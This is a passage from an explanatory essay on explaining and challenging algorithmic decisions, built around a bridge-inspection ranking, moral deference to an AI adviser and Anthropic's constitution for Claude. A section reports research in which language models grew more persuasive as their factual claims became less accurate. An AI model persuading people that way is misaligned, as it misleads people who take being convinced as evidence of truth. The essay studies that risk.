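A counterfactual may reveal a rule that nobody expected. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable rules from nonintuitive ones. An inscrutable rule is too complex for anyone to follow, such as a ranking that combines 300 small cues. A nonintuitive rule may be short and clear, but people can't see why it should hold.

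In 2013 *The Economist* reported a finding of this kind by Evolv, a company that analysed data about employees. People who applied for jobs using a web browser they had installed themselves, rather than the one that came with their computer, performed better and changed jobs less often. Anyone could understand a hiring rule based on this finding. A rejected applicant could check that the employer had applied it correctly, and could easily get a different result next time by installing another browser. They could still reasonably ask what their browser had to do with the job.

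Better tools for reading neural networks would help with inscrutable rules, but not with this question. People can think of a plausible story for almost any pattern, including fresh paint on the bridges. They might say, for example, that installing a browser shows initiative. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a system and why, including what they chose to predict and which data they used. Such a record can show where a strange rule came from. For the depot rule, it might show that inspectors used to check bridges near the depot more carefully.

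An intuitive rule isn't necessarily fair. People may readily accept a rule that matches their prejudices, and a rule that makes no sense to them may track something important. An odd rule is mainly a reason to test more when inspectors can drill to check it. More is at stake in a decision about a person, because a rule may predict well on average and still be a bad reason to turn that person away. The employer may know that browser choice predicts performance and still owe applicants a decision based on something connected with the work.

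### Explanations from those with power

The GDPR gives a right to the person whom a decision affects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people with power owe explanations to the whole political community. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Organisations use secret, complex and inscrutable computer systems to strengthen the power they have and to create new kinds of power.
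2. Such power is generally permissible only if those who hold it use proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
3. It isn't enough that these conditions hold. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that they do.
4. They can't find this out unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions, including the computer systems they rely on.

Accuracy alone doesn't make a ranking meet this requirement. If a stranger took over the road authority by fraud and made excellent choices about which bridges to inspect, the community would still have a complaint, and drilling more bridges wouldn't resolve it.

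The argument requires that competent members of the community can judge whether the authority is using its power properly. It doesn't require them to understand the learned principle fully, or every resident to follow the system. Much of what they need is in the authority's files: who approved the system, what goal they gave it, which data it uses and who can overrule it. But if the law forbids the authority to favour towns near its depot, the files can't show that the system complies. Somebody has to test the system for this favouritism, and the community needs to know both the result and how often the test detects favouritism when it is present.

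Critics reply that nobody holds people to this standard. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues asked whether demands for transparency impose a double standard on algorithms. An experienced official may be unable to say why an application looks wrong, and nobody can inspect the official's brain. The reasons people do give may be inventions, as in the experiment where participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Huang and Grote describe several conclusions critics draw from such arguments. Some would study a system's effects on society instead, some would have independent institutions certify systems as safe, as they do with medicines, and some deny any right to explanation. Huang and Grote object that all of these leave out the individual's own ability to act.

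The critics are right that officials can't trace the causes of their own decisions, but giving reasons still commits officials to claims that other people can check. When a judge writes that a witness was unreliable because the witness was abroad on the day in question, an appeal court can check the date. If the witness was at home, the court may overturn the judgment, whatever went on in the judge's mind. The road authority could do the same by having an engineer look at each of the 400 bridges and write down a reason for inspecting it. If the engineer finds a reason for only 300, the authority can offer only the system's record for the other 100.

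People also treat human hunches differently depending on their use. A detective may search a house's garden first because of a feeling, but no court should convict the owner because of it. By the same standard, the authority could use an unexplained rank to decide where to drill, but closing the only bridge to a village would require further evidence, such as what the inspectors found when they drilled. The authority is justified in treating the system more strictly than an engineer, because a fault in the ranking affects all 4,000 bridges at once, while an engineer's odd habits affect only the bridges that engineer looks after.

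### When no outcome can show who is right

The town's complaint about the school raises a harder problem. Suppose the authority asks an AI adviser how to prioritize different bridges, and it recommends giving a village's only bridge the same priority as a motorway bridge with fifty times the traffic. People may agree on the relevant facts, such as how long the detour would be, and still disagree about what the authority owes to a few isolated people compared with many others. Somebody may one day learn the answer to the forty-year question, but no future inspection will settle how much priority the village should get.

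The chief engineer could simply accept the adviser's answer, but would then lack an understanding of why it is right. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills, illustrates this gap with the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is trustworthy, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

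Hills treats understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases. The chief engineer who has only been given the weight for villages can't tell whether it should also apply to an island with a ferry, a factory with 200 workers, or a village with a second, longer road. An engineer who understood that the weight reflects how badly people need a way to reach a hospital could work out an answer for each.

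Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons, and to justify themselves to others. Acting for the right reasons matters less for a road authority, since the villagers probably care more about the bridge than about the engineer's character. But justification matters a great deal, because if people from a larger town ask why their bridge has to wait and are told "our adviser is usually right", they can dispute only the adviser's reliability.

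### The case for deferring

Other philosophers think people should sometimes defer. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, for example because they worry that their own interests are distorting their judgement. This seems sensible, and even admirable. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), imagines someone who tends to support their country's wars at first and later decides they were unjustified, and who has a friend who judges the wars better from the start. Enoch argues that this person should listen to the friend when the next war begins, because insisting on working it out alone would expose other people to a greater risk of wrongful harm for the sake of one's own moral achievement.

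Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer judges such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and the adviser 90 per cent. Over 100 decisions, an engineer who refused to defer would make about 20 more wrong ones, each harming a town. Hills's points about understanding are hard to weigh against that harm.

But nobody has those numbers. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that people can't check a supposed moral expert the way they can check a weather forecaster, because they have no independent access to the moral facts. Enoch's example avoids this problem by using the person's own later judgement as the standard. The person has changed their mind about several wars, each time towards the friend's view, and so has some evidence that the friend reaches the right view sooner.

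People could build a similar record for an AI adviser by noting its answers and comparing them with what they come to think after long reflection. This works only if their later judgement is independent of the adviser. If they spend the intervening years talking to it, they may come to agree with it because it was right or because it was persuasive.

The engineer can also take a middle course between deferring and working alone, by asking for the adviser's reasons, thinking about them and then deciding. Hills does not object to this use of advice, because the engineer ends up understanding the answer. This is also roughly what Anthropic hopes for. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training that describes how they should think and behave. In it, Anthropic admits that its understanding of ethics is limited and says it does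 not want to hold Claude to human mistakes. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too.

The constitution does not let Claude act on such an insight against people's wishes. Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present period. It may disagree openly and decline to help. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing the reasoning seems. Anthropic's reason is that people don't have the same evidence as Claude, and should be able to trust it based on the evidence they do have.

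Anthropic accepts that, under this plan, people will go on making a mistake if the model is right about it but fails to convince anyone. The plan also relies on people being more easily convinced by good arguments than by bad ones.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Research on persuasion makes that last assumption doubtful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of almost 77,000 participants through conversation. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

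Conversation is also how Anthropic wants a wiser AI system to make its case to people. If a model can become more convincing while its claims become less accurate, people can't assume that an argument is good because it convinced them.

None of this shows that people were wrong to change their minds. They may have heard good arguments. The difficulty is that a change of mind is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. As with the salt and depot principles, the odds change only by the ratio

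P(convinced | claim is true) / P(convinced | claim is false)

Suppose the engineer thinks a claim about villages is as likely to be true as false. An ordinary colleague convinces the engineer of 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 3, so once convinced, the engineer should think the claim 75 per cent likely to be true. An AI adviser convinces the engineer of 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. That ratio is only 1.06, so the figure should rise to just 51 per cent, although the engineer will probably feel surer after talking to the AI adviser.

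The authority can estimate how serious this problem is without knowing the right answer. It could split twenty engineers into two groups of ten and have the adviser argue to one group that villages should count for more, and to the other that they shouldn't. If nine engineers in each group agree with the adviser, their agreement is almost no evidence of how much villages should count, since the adviser must have argued for the wrong answer in one group. If nine agree in the first group and two in the second, the arguments for counting villages more are probably better, or else they fit what the engineers already believed. The authority could repeat the exercise with villagers to help tell which explanation is right.

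### What a challenge needs

If a good record doesn't show that a decision is justified to the person affected, and being persuaded doesn't show that a value is right, people need a way to object that depends on neither. The cases in this area suggest four conditions for it.

- Notice. The town has to know that a computer ranked its bridge, what the rank was and what follows from it. Dun & Bradstreet's customer received a favourable score that didn't match the one used against her, so at first she had the wrong decision to argue with.
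- Grounds. The town needs something to base an objection on. It should see its bridge's file, be able to ask what would change the rank, and know the authority's reasons for using the system and for the weights it gives to traffic and isolation. A town that finds out-of-date repair records needs only the file. A town that objects to the treatment of villages needs the weights, and doesn't need to know how the system detects rust.
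- An independent reviewer. The seller shouldn't judge complaints about its own product, and neither should another copy of the same model, which may share its faults. The reviewer must be able to see trade secrets and run the system on altered files. For a disagreement about values, technical skill isn't enough. An elected council, or a panel that includes villagers, has a better claim to decide how much isolation should count.
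- Power to change the result. The reviewer must be able to move the bridge up the list and, if the fault lies in the principle, to have the whole list corrected. Otherwise only the towns that complained will benefit.

The Austrian customer's case, which concerned a contract worth 10 euros a month, shows how much the last condition matters. In October 2019 a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining her score properly. The decision was final and enforceable, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying the company had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, and the Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after she had won. The Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.
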